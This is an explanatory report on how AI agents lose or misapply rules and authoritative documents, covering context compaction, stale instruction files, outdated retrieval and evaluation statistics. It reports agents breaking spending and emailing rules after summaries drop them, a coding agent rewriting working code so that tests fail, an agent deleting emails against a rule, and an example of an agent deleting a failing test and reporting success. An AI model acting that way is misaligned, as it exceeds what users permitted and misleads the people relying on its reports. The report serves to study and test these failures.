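In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do after a summary drops a rule. Each session started with a rule, continued with unrelated work and ended with a request to do something the rule prohibited. The nine rules included a ban on emailing people outside the company and a $100 spending limit. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

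With the full session in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of sessions. The study covers 1,323 sessions under seven conditions, so each of these two figures comes from 189 sessions. Agents that had never received the rule took the prohibited action in 47% of sessions, so compaction removed most, but not all, of the rule's effect.

Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for five company-specific rules, but by only 6 for four rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

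Chen found that agents never broke a rule that survived the summary, but broke 38% of those that did not. These figures include sessions in which an attacker tried to remove the rule. In a separate check of 81 compaction sessions, three AI judges decided by majority whether the rule had survived, and the violation rates were 0% for rules that had and 40% for rules that had not. Only 18 of the 81 summaries kept the rule, so the true violation rate for surviving rules could be as high as about 15%.

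A summary that keeps the rule might also be better in other ways that could explain the difference. Chen therefore edited summaries for GLM-5.1, changing only whether they included the rule. The agent took the prohibited action 60% of the time when the rule was missing, and never when it was restored to the same summary. This is much stronger evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, though it comes from one model.

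GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, which Chen takes as evidence that length wasn't responsible. But that context is much shorter than Gamage's sessions, which reached about 35,000 tokens, so a rule could still lose force in a longer session without compaction.

In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another continued the session. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation, out of 15 for each combination.

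| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continued | GLM continued | Claude continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from either of the other models' summaries. Its good result in the main test therefore came mostly from the summaries it wrote. The agent also matters, because after a DeepSeek summary, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

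The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came in a user message, 45 when it came from saved memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, because the harness didn't compact that message. The model could still read the rule, so this result doesn't show that it gives more weight to system messages.

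The 30% figure partly reflects Chen's choice of short summaries. In a test of different lengths, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7% when summaries could have 300 words. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate rose to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, to 78% after four rounds. A long session could therefore still lose the clerk's rule, even with long summaries.

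### Rules that get lost between agents

A rule can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose the clerk's agent asks a payment agent to "process the outstanding invoices" but doesn't mention that the clerk must approve them first. The payment agent never receives the rule, so its context is much like one where compaction has deleted it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, define constraint drift as a safety rule's loss of "operational force" as work passes through a system of agents. A rule has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the agent's permissions, can be checked against what the action does, and leaves a record that lets someone reconstruct the decision.

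Li and colleagues distinguish five ways a standing rule can lose force. In memory drift, a summary or saved note omits or distorts the rule. Authority drift widens an agent's permissions, as when permission to read a file turns into permission to edit it. In information-flow drift, private data passes through internal messages or tools. Accountability drift leaves too little evidence to justify an action. In utility-induced drift, the agent weakens a rule to complete the task, for example by deleting a failing test and then reporting success.

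These categories can help a reviewer decide where to look, but they don't show how common each problem is. Li and colleagues support their argument with 4,979 recorded sessions from systems that handled sensitive information. Private information appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of sessions and in messages between agents in 68.8%. A simulated filter on the final answers reduced the 27.2% to 2.9% but left the rate for messages between agents unchanged.

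This is good evidence that an answer can look safe even when there was a leak earlier in the process. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the analysis doesn't show that the agents followed the privacy rules at first and stopped later.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in a simulation. Both figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they shouldn't serve as estimates for deployed agents.

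### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy for compaction is constraint pinning. The harness keeps the exact text of the rule outside the part of the session it compacts, and adds that text back to the context after every summary. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models.

A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted context.

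Putting a rule back doesn't always work so well. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first user message after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent may have had both a rule against acting and a summary that presented deletion as its job. A harness that pins a rule should also check that the summary doesn't contradict it.

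Pinning also requires the harness to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that collects rules from the conversation and adds them to the summary. It kept over 90% of the rules in their main tests, and models then chose the action that followed the rule 93 to 96% of the time. Extraction works best for explicit rules. If the clerk only says that she likes to look at large payments, the harness may not recognise that she wants to approve them.

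She may also change the rule. If she says at noon that the agent can pay invoices under $500 without asking, the harness has to replace the pinned text. Otherwise the old rule will return after every compaction, while the summary may omit the message that changed it.

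## What happens when the authoritative document is out of date

A system that follows an out-of-date document can miss an update, which is the opposite error to a wrong override. This can happen with a pinned rule that the clerk has since relaxed, or with the January contract once the amendment is in force.

The January contract reads the same in October, so nothing in the text shows that it is out of date. Some of the most direct research on this error concerns coding agents, since researchers can compare a project's documentation with its code.

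### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Developers record how to build, test and write code for a project in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, but they often forget to update them when the code changes. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 356 public code repositories. In 23.0% of them, the checker flagged references as pointing to code that no longer existed. This figure is rough because only 32 of the 50 flagged references that one researcher inspected were clearly outdated, while the checker missed any reference that developers had added after the file's first version.

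Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file gave one convention and all the existing code followed another. In one project, the file told agents to report status messages with "print", while the code used "logging". The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. For each kind, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so an agent's general preference for one convention couldn't favour either source.

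The agents were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol. They had to add a feature that involved four or five choices between conventions, and the request didn't mention any of these choices. Each agent worked on every project twice with only the outdated file and twice with an added sentence about precedence, for a total of 320 runs.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. The main exceptions were conventions about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

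Claude Code mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the current code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it treated the current code as the mistake and listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one case, Codex had removed a definition that the tests needed to import.

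The result fits earlier work by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026). In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, they found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials, even when the standard led to worse code.

### One sentence about precedence

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

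| Result | Outdated file only | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that matched the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Choices that matched the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Replies that named a conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

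Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The harness inserts the instruction file as an instruction, and Claude Code adds a note that the model must follow it exactly. The code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a source file. Models trained on the instruction hierarchy rank tool output below instructions, so an outdated line in the instruction file outweighs the code it describes. On this account, the added sentence works because it is also an instruction.

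They predicted from this explanation that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the sentence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but they don't rule out other explanations. An agent might treat a written convention as the best evidence of what the team wants, however the text arrives, and a clear statement to the contrary would then change its choice too. Delivering the same file as a tool result would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't test this.

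The sentence's position may also have helped. Both harnesses put the user's file before the project's file in the same message, and in the WhoWins experiments, models usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a message.

### When the file is right and the code is wrong

In all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source, but sometimes the code is outdated instead. If a team decides to move from "print" to "logging" and writes the new convention in CLAUDE.md before changing the old modules, an agent with the precedence sentence would probably keep writing "print".

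The agent could see the same text in both situations, with one convention in the file and another in the code. If the files in Xu and Wu's projects had been the newer source, the agents would have had the same input and made the same choices, so the sentence would have produced the wrong convention 91.4% of the time.

The study is therefore strong evidence that a user can tell an agent which source to follow, but it doesn't show that an agent can work out which source is current. The agent needs other evidence for that, such as the dates of the relevant changes or a note that the team is partway through a migration. A test of this ability would have to mix outdated files with unfinished migrations.

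The sentence is still a reasonable default for conventions. New code at least matches the code around it, the agents stopped rewriting working modules, and when a conflict is reported, a developer can correct whichever source is wrong.

### Rules and descriptions

Xu and Wu point out that instruction files mix rules about what the agent should do, such as "Run the tests before you commit," with descriptions of the code, such as "We use print for progress messages." The agent can check a description like this by reading the code.

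To tell whether a line in the document is a rule or a description, a reader can ask what should be fixed when the line doesn't match practice. A rule still applies when people break it, so an agent told to run the tests should run them even if nobody has done so for a month. But if the document says that modules use something other than "logging", and every module uses "logging", the line is a false description and somebody should correct it.

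An instruction phrased as a command, such as "Use print() for progress messages", may only record how the code looked when someone wrote the instruction. By contrast, the code editor VS Code has a style rule against unnecessary parentheses around a single parameter. *ContextCov* (2026) uses it as an example of a rule that an agent might break because it has often seen the other style in training. The rule wouldn't be outdated just because some older files in the project had the extra parentheses.

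Many lines contain both a rule and a description. In "Test your changes with the files in tests/ifds", the rule is to test changes and the description is where the tests are. If the folder moves, the description becomes false, but the agent should still find the tests and run them.

The same distinction applies to the clerk's documents. Clause 14.2 of the contract is a rule, and it stays in force even if the customer usually pays after 30 days. A line in the clerk's handbook that gives the supplier's term as 45 days describes the contract, so the assistant can check it against the signed documents, where it should find the amendment.

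### What an outdated command costs

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved. Another gave the old location of a piece of code, and the third explained how to add a component in a folder that no longer existed. Claude Code had to fix 22 planted bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. The researchers repeated this five to seven times with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs.

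The table shows how many runs used the obsolete path.

| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No task required the file named in the outdated code location, so the agents had no reason to look there. The test command mattered much more because every fix ended with a test. After the researchers removed the procedure, the agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

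The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This exploratory difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They found no overall difference in tool calls for Haiku or for the other two lines, though Haiku's runs varied so much that the researchers could have missed one. With the test command removed, Sonnet again typically needed 7.8 calls.

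A test command that runs no tests is a more serious problem than two extra calls. The outdated command found no tests and ended with an error, but the agents had piped its output through a program that shortens text, so the system reported that program's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet eventually fixed the bug in all 40 runs, but on a harder task an agent might stop after an empty check and deliver a faulty fix.

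Agents found the right location in 130 of the 133 runs that used an obsolete path. They mentioned the outdated line in only 21 final replies and never corrected the file or suggested correcting it. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was defensible. But when agents don't mention the line, the next session will probably run into the same problem.

### Retrieved documents that used to be correct

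An outdated medical guideline looks much like a current one and, unlike a missing folder, doesn't produce an error that an agent can notice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers have changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

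The researchers asked each question without a document and then with a single outdated one. They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model was right the first time and not the second. Without a document, Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly. With the outdated document, it failed to answer 58 of those 64 correctly, a poisoning rate of 91%. Across four open-weight models and four subjects, the rate ranged from 17% to 91%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine but only 12 of 46 in law.

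The highest rates are partly due to the prompt. For the four open-weight models, the prompt described the outdated document as the most current one and told the models to follow it over their prior knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 30%. Adding only the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. A developer who tells an assistant to always trust retrieved documents may therefore cause many of these errors.

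Ignoring the documents would also be a mistake, because models given the up-to-date medical document correctly answered 97 to 100% of the questions they had missed on their own.

The researchers also tested whether a model could tell when a document stopped applying. They took 50 of the reversals and asked about the same old text on two dates, one while the guidance was valid and one after its replacement. They measured:

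applicability gap = share of old answers while valid − share of old answers after replacement

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
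| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The failures in the first column are partly due to missing information. A model can't tell from a publication date when a document was withdrawn, so it has to guess unless it has learned the withdrawal date elsewhere. The other columns show that the larger models can apply an end date when they have one. A note that the 45-day term covers only invoices issued before October 1 should therefore help the clerk's assistant more than the contract's signing date would.

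A model may recognise that a document is outdated and still fail to give the current answer. When Ahmed and colleagues asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of 53 questions it had answered correctly on its own. This resembles Claude Code reporting a conflict and then following the file, but Llama also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so it was poor at telling outdated documents from current ones.

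### Newer documents that never reach the model

A search tool can also make a model miss an update by returning only the old document. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The search finds the original warning, but ranks the note announcing the fix 420th among 2,300 documents because it shares little wording with the question. The model then answers that the flaw is unpatched.

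Finding the current version of a fact isn't always enough to get a correct answer. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested agent memory on 892 facts that had changed, such as which team someone plays for. Two methods of managing the memory returned the same top result for every test question. But when the results had no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points with one model reading the results and 65.6 points with another, probably because one method also returned outdated versions further down the list.

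### Official documents with several versions

An old version can also be the right one, as when an auditor asks about an invoice from March. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (*Time Present and Time Past*, 2026) tested this with 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Many of the documents amend earlier ones, stating what they replace and when the change takes effect. The researchers used a language model to help write 3,050 questions of eight types, and experts checked the questions.

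The best average score among nine models was 35.4% when they answered from memory, 58.1% when they had clauses that a search tool had found, and 68.5% when they had the full documents behind each question. The table shows the range of scores with the full documents.

| Task | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 74–88% |
| Find the value in force on a given date | 52–75% |
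| Find the value in force some time before or after a given date | 36–68% |
| Answer correctly when the prompt also states a wrong version | 15–28% |

Finding a value was much easier for the models than choosing between versions. In the last task, the prompt began by confidently stating the wrong version, and even the best model usually failed despite having the correct documents. An answer with the wrong date usually got no credit, but the same strict scoring applied to the second and third tasks.

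The documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, so scores may be higher on simpler contracts. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the strongest available. The last task is still a realistic warning for the clerk, who could easily paste an old payment term into her question.

### Tools that return the wrong value

An accounting system may still list 45 days because nobody updated it after the amendment. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler conflict, between a tool's result and what a model had learned in training. They asked 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a correct result, an incorrect result, an error message or no result. Testing each question with these four tool outcomes and three prompt wordings produced 6,504 test cases.

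The table shows the results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had further training to follow instructions.

| Model's own answer | Tool's result | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's result in 78.4–86.0% |

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its right answer in 21% of cases and followed a correct tool in 96%.

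In Xu and Wu's study, models usually followed an instruction when it conflicted with tool output, while the models here usually followed tool output when it conflicted with their own knowledge. In both cases, which source was correct made little difference.

Relying on the tool is still sensible for a model that gets few answers right on its own, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only about 30% of the questions correctly without it. If a tool is right 90% of the time, independently of whether the model is right, then only the tool is right in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases, and only the model is right in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the tool about 95% of the time. The low figures in the first row therefore don't show that these models should rely less on tools in general.

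The models' failure to mention the disagreement is harder to defend. Two annotators read 120 replies in which a model had received an incorrect result, and none mentioned the disagreement. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged comments, but without one a user would have had no reason to check the result.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of right answers it kept by 13 percentage points, but the model also followed correct tool results 7 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 61 points less often. Further training on both correct and incorrect results had mixed effects. Gemma-2-9B kept 17 points more of its right answers and followed correct results more often, while Mistral-7B kept 42 points more but followed correct results 28 points less often.

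## Testing a system and finding the cause of a failure

A team that tested Mistral-7B only with incorrect tool results would have seen the benefit of its further training but not the drawback. A fair test of the clerk's assistant needs some cases where the contract should take priority and some where a newer document should.

### Writing matched cases

Test cases work best in pairs that differ only in the fact that determines authority. In one case, the assistant has the January contract, which sets 45 days, and a June message from a salesperson that gives 30 days, so the right answer is 45 days. In the other, the message is replaced by a June amendment with the same length and wording but signed by both companies, so the right answer is 30 days.

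Two reviewers should apply the precedence rule to every case before anyone runs the test, and rewrite any case they disagree on. The two numbers should be swapped in half of the pairs, so that a system that tends to guess 30 days doesn't appear to be using good judgement.

A few other test cases are useful. If the assistant still answers wrongly when given only the contract, a conflict between documents isn't the cause. If it gets a contract and an email that agree, it shouldn't report a disagreement. If only one company has signed the amendment, it should ask.

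The team can then vary one feature at a time.

| Feature | Variation |
|---|---|
| Order | The newer text comes before or after the contract |
| Date | The newer text is a week or a year later than the contract |
| Label | The newer text has a plain heading or "FINAL TERMS" |
| Repetition | The newer text appears once, or again in six quoted replies |
| Length | The context has 1,000 or 50,000 tokens of unrelated letters |

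None of these variations changes the right answer. Moving the amendment's date to before the contract would change it, so that variation doesn't belong in the table. Laddha and colleagues used this kind of design in WhoWins and found that the effect of order depended on the message layout. A team should therefore test order in whichever layouts its harness uses.

### Scoring the reply and the action

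An assistant could tell the clerk that payment is due in 45 days and then schedule it for day 30, so the test should score the reply and the action separately. Ordinary code can check the action by reading the payment date in a test copy of the accounting system. A separate score should cover whether the reply mentions the conflict, because Claude Code usually mentioned the conflict with an outdated file but followed the file anyway.

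The two main measures are:

wrong-override rate = cases where the system followed the competing content / all cases where the artefact should prevail

missed-update rate = cases where the system followed the old artefact / all cases where a valid update should prevail

Three crude systems show why a team has to report both rates, along with how often the system asks instead of answering.

| System | Wrong-override rate | Missed-update rate | Asks |
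|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the contract | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always follows the newest text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks the clerk | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of case, the first two systems each get half of them right, so a tester could not distinguish them by overall accuracy alone.

The test should also let the system decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment on conflicting tables and added the option "Can't be answered". Most models still chose a side in more than half of the cases, although nothing in the context could settle the question.

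Code can't easily check whether a reply discloses a conflict, so teams often use another language model as a judge. The judge needs a definition of a conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts different figures or contradictory facts as a conflict, but not different wording or a different level of detail. A reply misses the conflict if it combines the sources into one conclusion without acknowledging that they disagree. People should also label a sample of replies to check the judge's verdicts.

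### How much the numbers can show

Suppose the team runs 100 cases in which the contract should prevail, once with the email last and once with it first. The assistant wrongly follows the email in 34 cases when the email comes last and in 12 when it comes first, an order effect of 22 percentage points.

Another 100 cases would give somewhat different numbers. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a simple rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

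(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The interval is 25 to 44% when the email comes last and 7 to 20% when it comes first.

Many evaluations use the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The Wilson interval stayed reliable in small tests.

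The team should test the order effect by comparing each case's two results, since the same 100 cases ran in both orders. Suppose the cases divide like this.

| | Right with email first | Wrong with email first |
|---|---|---|
| Right with email last | 62 | 4 |
| Wrong with email last | 26 | 8 |

McNemar's test uses only the 30 cases where the outcome changed. If order made no difference, each case would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would have a probability of about 0.00006, so chance is a poor explanation.

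The size of the effect is less certain. If b and c are the two counts of changed cases and n is the total number of cases, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With b = 26, c = 4 and n = 100, this is 5.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 32 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a slightly wider interval, 11 to 33 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because cases that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, and pairing removes that shared variation.

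These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the team wrote ten contracts and made ten small variations of each, it has fewer than 100 independent cases, because an assistant that fails on one version of a contract will probably fail on others. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, here all the variations of one contract, when calculating the interval. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) did this in a study of conflicting sources that used 32 templates, each tested in both orders. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired and grouped results like these.

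A model can also give different answers to the same input, so it helps to run each case several times and average its scores. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, four runs per question halve the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires new cases. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise, because the test would then measure a different system from the one in use.

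*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful check on the whole procedure, which is to compare two samples from the same model under the same conditions. If the team's analysis often finds an "effect" in such comparisons, the analysis is flawed.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the team improves the assistant and then sees no wrong overrides in 60 independent runs. The simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is clearly too narrow. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of 60 runs without a failure would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. That is unlikely but possible, so the true rate could still be about 5%, which would mean about 50 mistakes in 1,000 such conflicts.

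If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The team needs about 300 such runs to bring this limit below 1%.

Running 12 cases five times each provides fewer than 60 independent observations. If each case always gives the same result, there are only 12, and the test still allows a failure rate of 22%.

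### Whether agents notice a conflict before acting

Published benchmarks can show what to expect, but they measure different things. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with a simulated user and working tools. In 71 tasks, the user relied on a false fact, such as that sushi comes from Korea, when asking for an import tariff. In 93 retail tasks, the customer's name didn't match the account for the email address they gave. In 74 personal-assistant tasks, the user wanted the agent to use an outdated record, such as a phone number marked "Not in Use".

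An agent passed only if it identified the conflict and didn't reveal or change protected data. The table shows the pass rates for five of the models after people checked the results.

| Model | False fact | Mismatched identity | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |
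| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 12% | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of all nine models on outdated records and lowest on false facts. So a team can't assume an agent that notices an old phone number will also notice an invalid change to a contract.

Each model attempted each task only once. Gemini passed 59 of the 74 tasks with outdated records, which gives an interval of 69 to 87% for its pass rate. All the tasks contain a conflict, so the scores don't show how often a model would report a conflict where none exists. In the personal-assistant tasks, the newer record is the valid one, so a preference for anything new would help the agent choose correctly. These tasks test whether the agent misses an update, but not whether it wrongly lets newer text override a valid record.

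In one task, GPT-5.1 worked out that a phone number had expired but then used it after the user insisted. A single example can't show how common this is, but a team can easily test for it by adding a second turn in which the clerk insists on the wrong payment term.

### Whether replies disclose a conflict

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that answer from retrieved documents. Its benchmark is built from the query logs of businesses in China and includes 309 cases in which the documents contradict each other. The 13 models detected the contradiction in between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of these cases. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

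Only 27 of the conflicts occurred naturally, and the researchers created the other 282. On average, the models recognised 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the artificial ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another language model scored the replies, and people checked a sample of 150. On whether a reply recognised the conflict, the scoring model's agreement with people was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

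All 13 models recognised more conflicts when their instructions included an explicit rule for handling evidence. The rule may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases with a rule may have been easier.

In this benchmark, an assistant can miss a conflict without letting the wrong source override the authoritative one. If it answers "45 days" without mentioning the email, it has failed to report the conflict, but its answer is correct.

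In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They used only questions that all five could usually answer correctly without a document. In multiple-choice tests, the models flagged the conflict in about a third of their replies.

Luo and colleagues distinguish "silent adoption", in which a model follows the false document without mentioning any conflict, from "flagged adoption", in which it mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in their replies. A team that reads only the reasoning could therefore overestimate how often the model warns users.

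In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A test with an absurd payment term, such as 900 days, would probably make the clerk's assistant look more likely to flag conflicts than it is. A model may not flag the conflict when an email gives 30 days, because that term looks normal.

In these conflicts, a document contradicted the model's own knowledge, so the rates may differ when two documents contradict each other. The models also rated how plausible the documents were, and experts might have rated them differently.

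### A score that ignores authority

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a method for longer replies. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, then decides whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. One score, CS-C, is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The other, CS-R, is an average over all the claims of:

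contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both. On 2,293 examples, the method correctly decided whether a claim had conflicting evidence 93% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then had models write reports from contradictory documents. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C fell from 0.513 with a basic prompt to 0.502 with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.539 to 0.558. The scoring may be part of the problem. If a report attributes each figure to its source, the method may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts.

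Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores treat all documents as equally reliable, which is a more serious limitation for the clerk's case. Suppose the contract gives 45 days, and the salesperson's email, which says 30, reaches the assistant as seven documents because of the quoted replies. The answer "45 days" has a CS-R of 7/8, or 0.88, while the wrong answer, "30 days", gets a better score of 1/8, or 0.13.

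This can also affect a system that uses the scores to correct itself. Telling four models about the conflicts in their evidence raised their accuracy on a general test of truthfulness by 1 to 4 points. But one model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore to a wrong one because several documents supported it. ConflictScore is better suited to questions on which no document has final authority.

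### Diagnosing one bad answer

A test can show that the assistant often follows the email. To find out why it did so in one session, a reviewer needs the trace, which is the record of everything the harness sent to the model and everything the model did. The conversation on the clerk's screen isn't enough, because it leaves out search results, summaries and hidden instructions.

The reviewer should first check that the answer was wrong. If the archive contains a valid amendment that sets 30 days, the assistant was right and the contract was out of date. Otherwise, the reviewer should read the exact input for the model call that produced the answer and search it for clause 14.2.

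| What the trace shows | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The contract never appears | The harness didn't load it | Add the clause and rerun |
| A file name or link appears, but no tool call opens it | The agent never opened it | Add the clause and rerun |
| An earlier input has the clause, but the final one has only a summary | Compaction removed it | Restore the clause and rerun |
| The final input has both the clause and the email | The email overrode the contract | Delete the email and rerun |

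The reviewer should do the reruns in a test environment so that the agent doesn't pay another invoice. Before changing anything, the reviewer should run the original input about 20 times. If the assistant answers "30 days" only once in those 20 runs, almost any change will seem to fix the problem.

When restoring a clause, the reviewer should put it where it would normally appear. The system might follow a copy at the end of the context because of its position, and the reviewer would then overestimate how much the clause's absence mattered. Chen's test with a restored rule is a good example to follow.

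If the clause was present, deleting the email shows whether it affected the answer. Replacing the email with unrelated text of the same length is better, because it keeps the rest of the context in the same position. If the assistant still answers 30 days, the figure may come from another copy of the email, one of the assistant's earlier replies, or its training.

If deleting the email corrects the answer, the reviewer can find out what gave the email so much influence. They can swap the order of the two documents, remove the "FINAL TERMS" heading, remove the quoted copies or change the date, starting from the original input each time. Suppose the results are as follows.

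| Version | Answers of 30 days in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Email deleted | 0 |
| Order swapped | 6 |
| Heading removed | 17 |

In this session, order clearly mattered. The heading had no visible effect, though a small effect could easily go unnoticed in 20 runs. The team has to return to its full set of cases to find out whether order matters in general.
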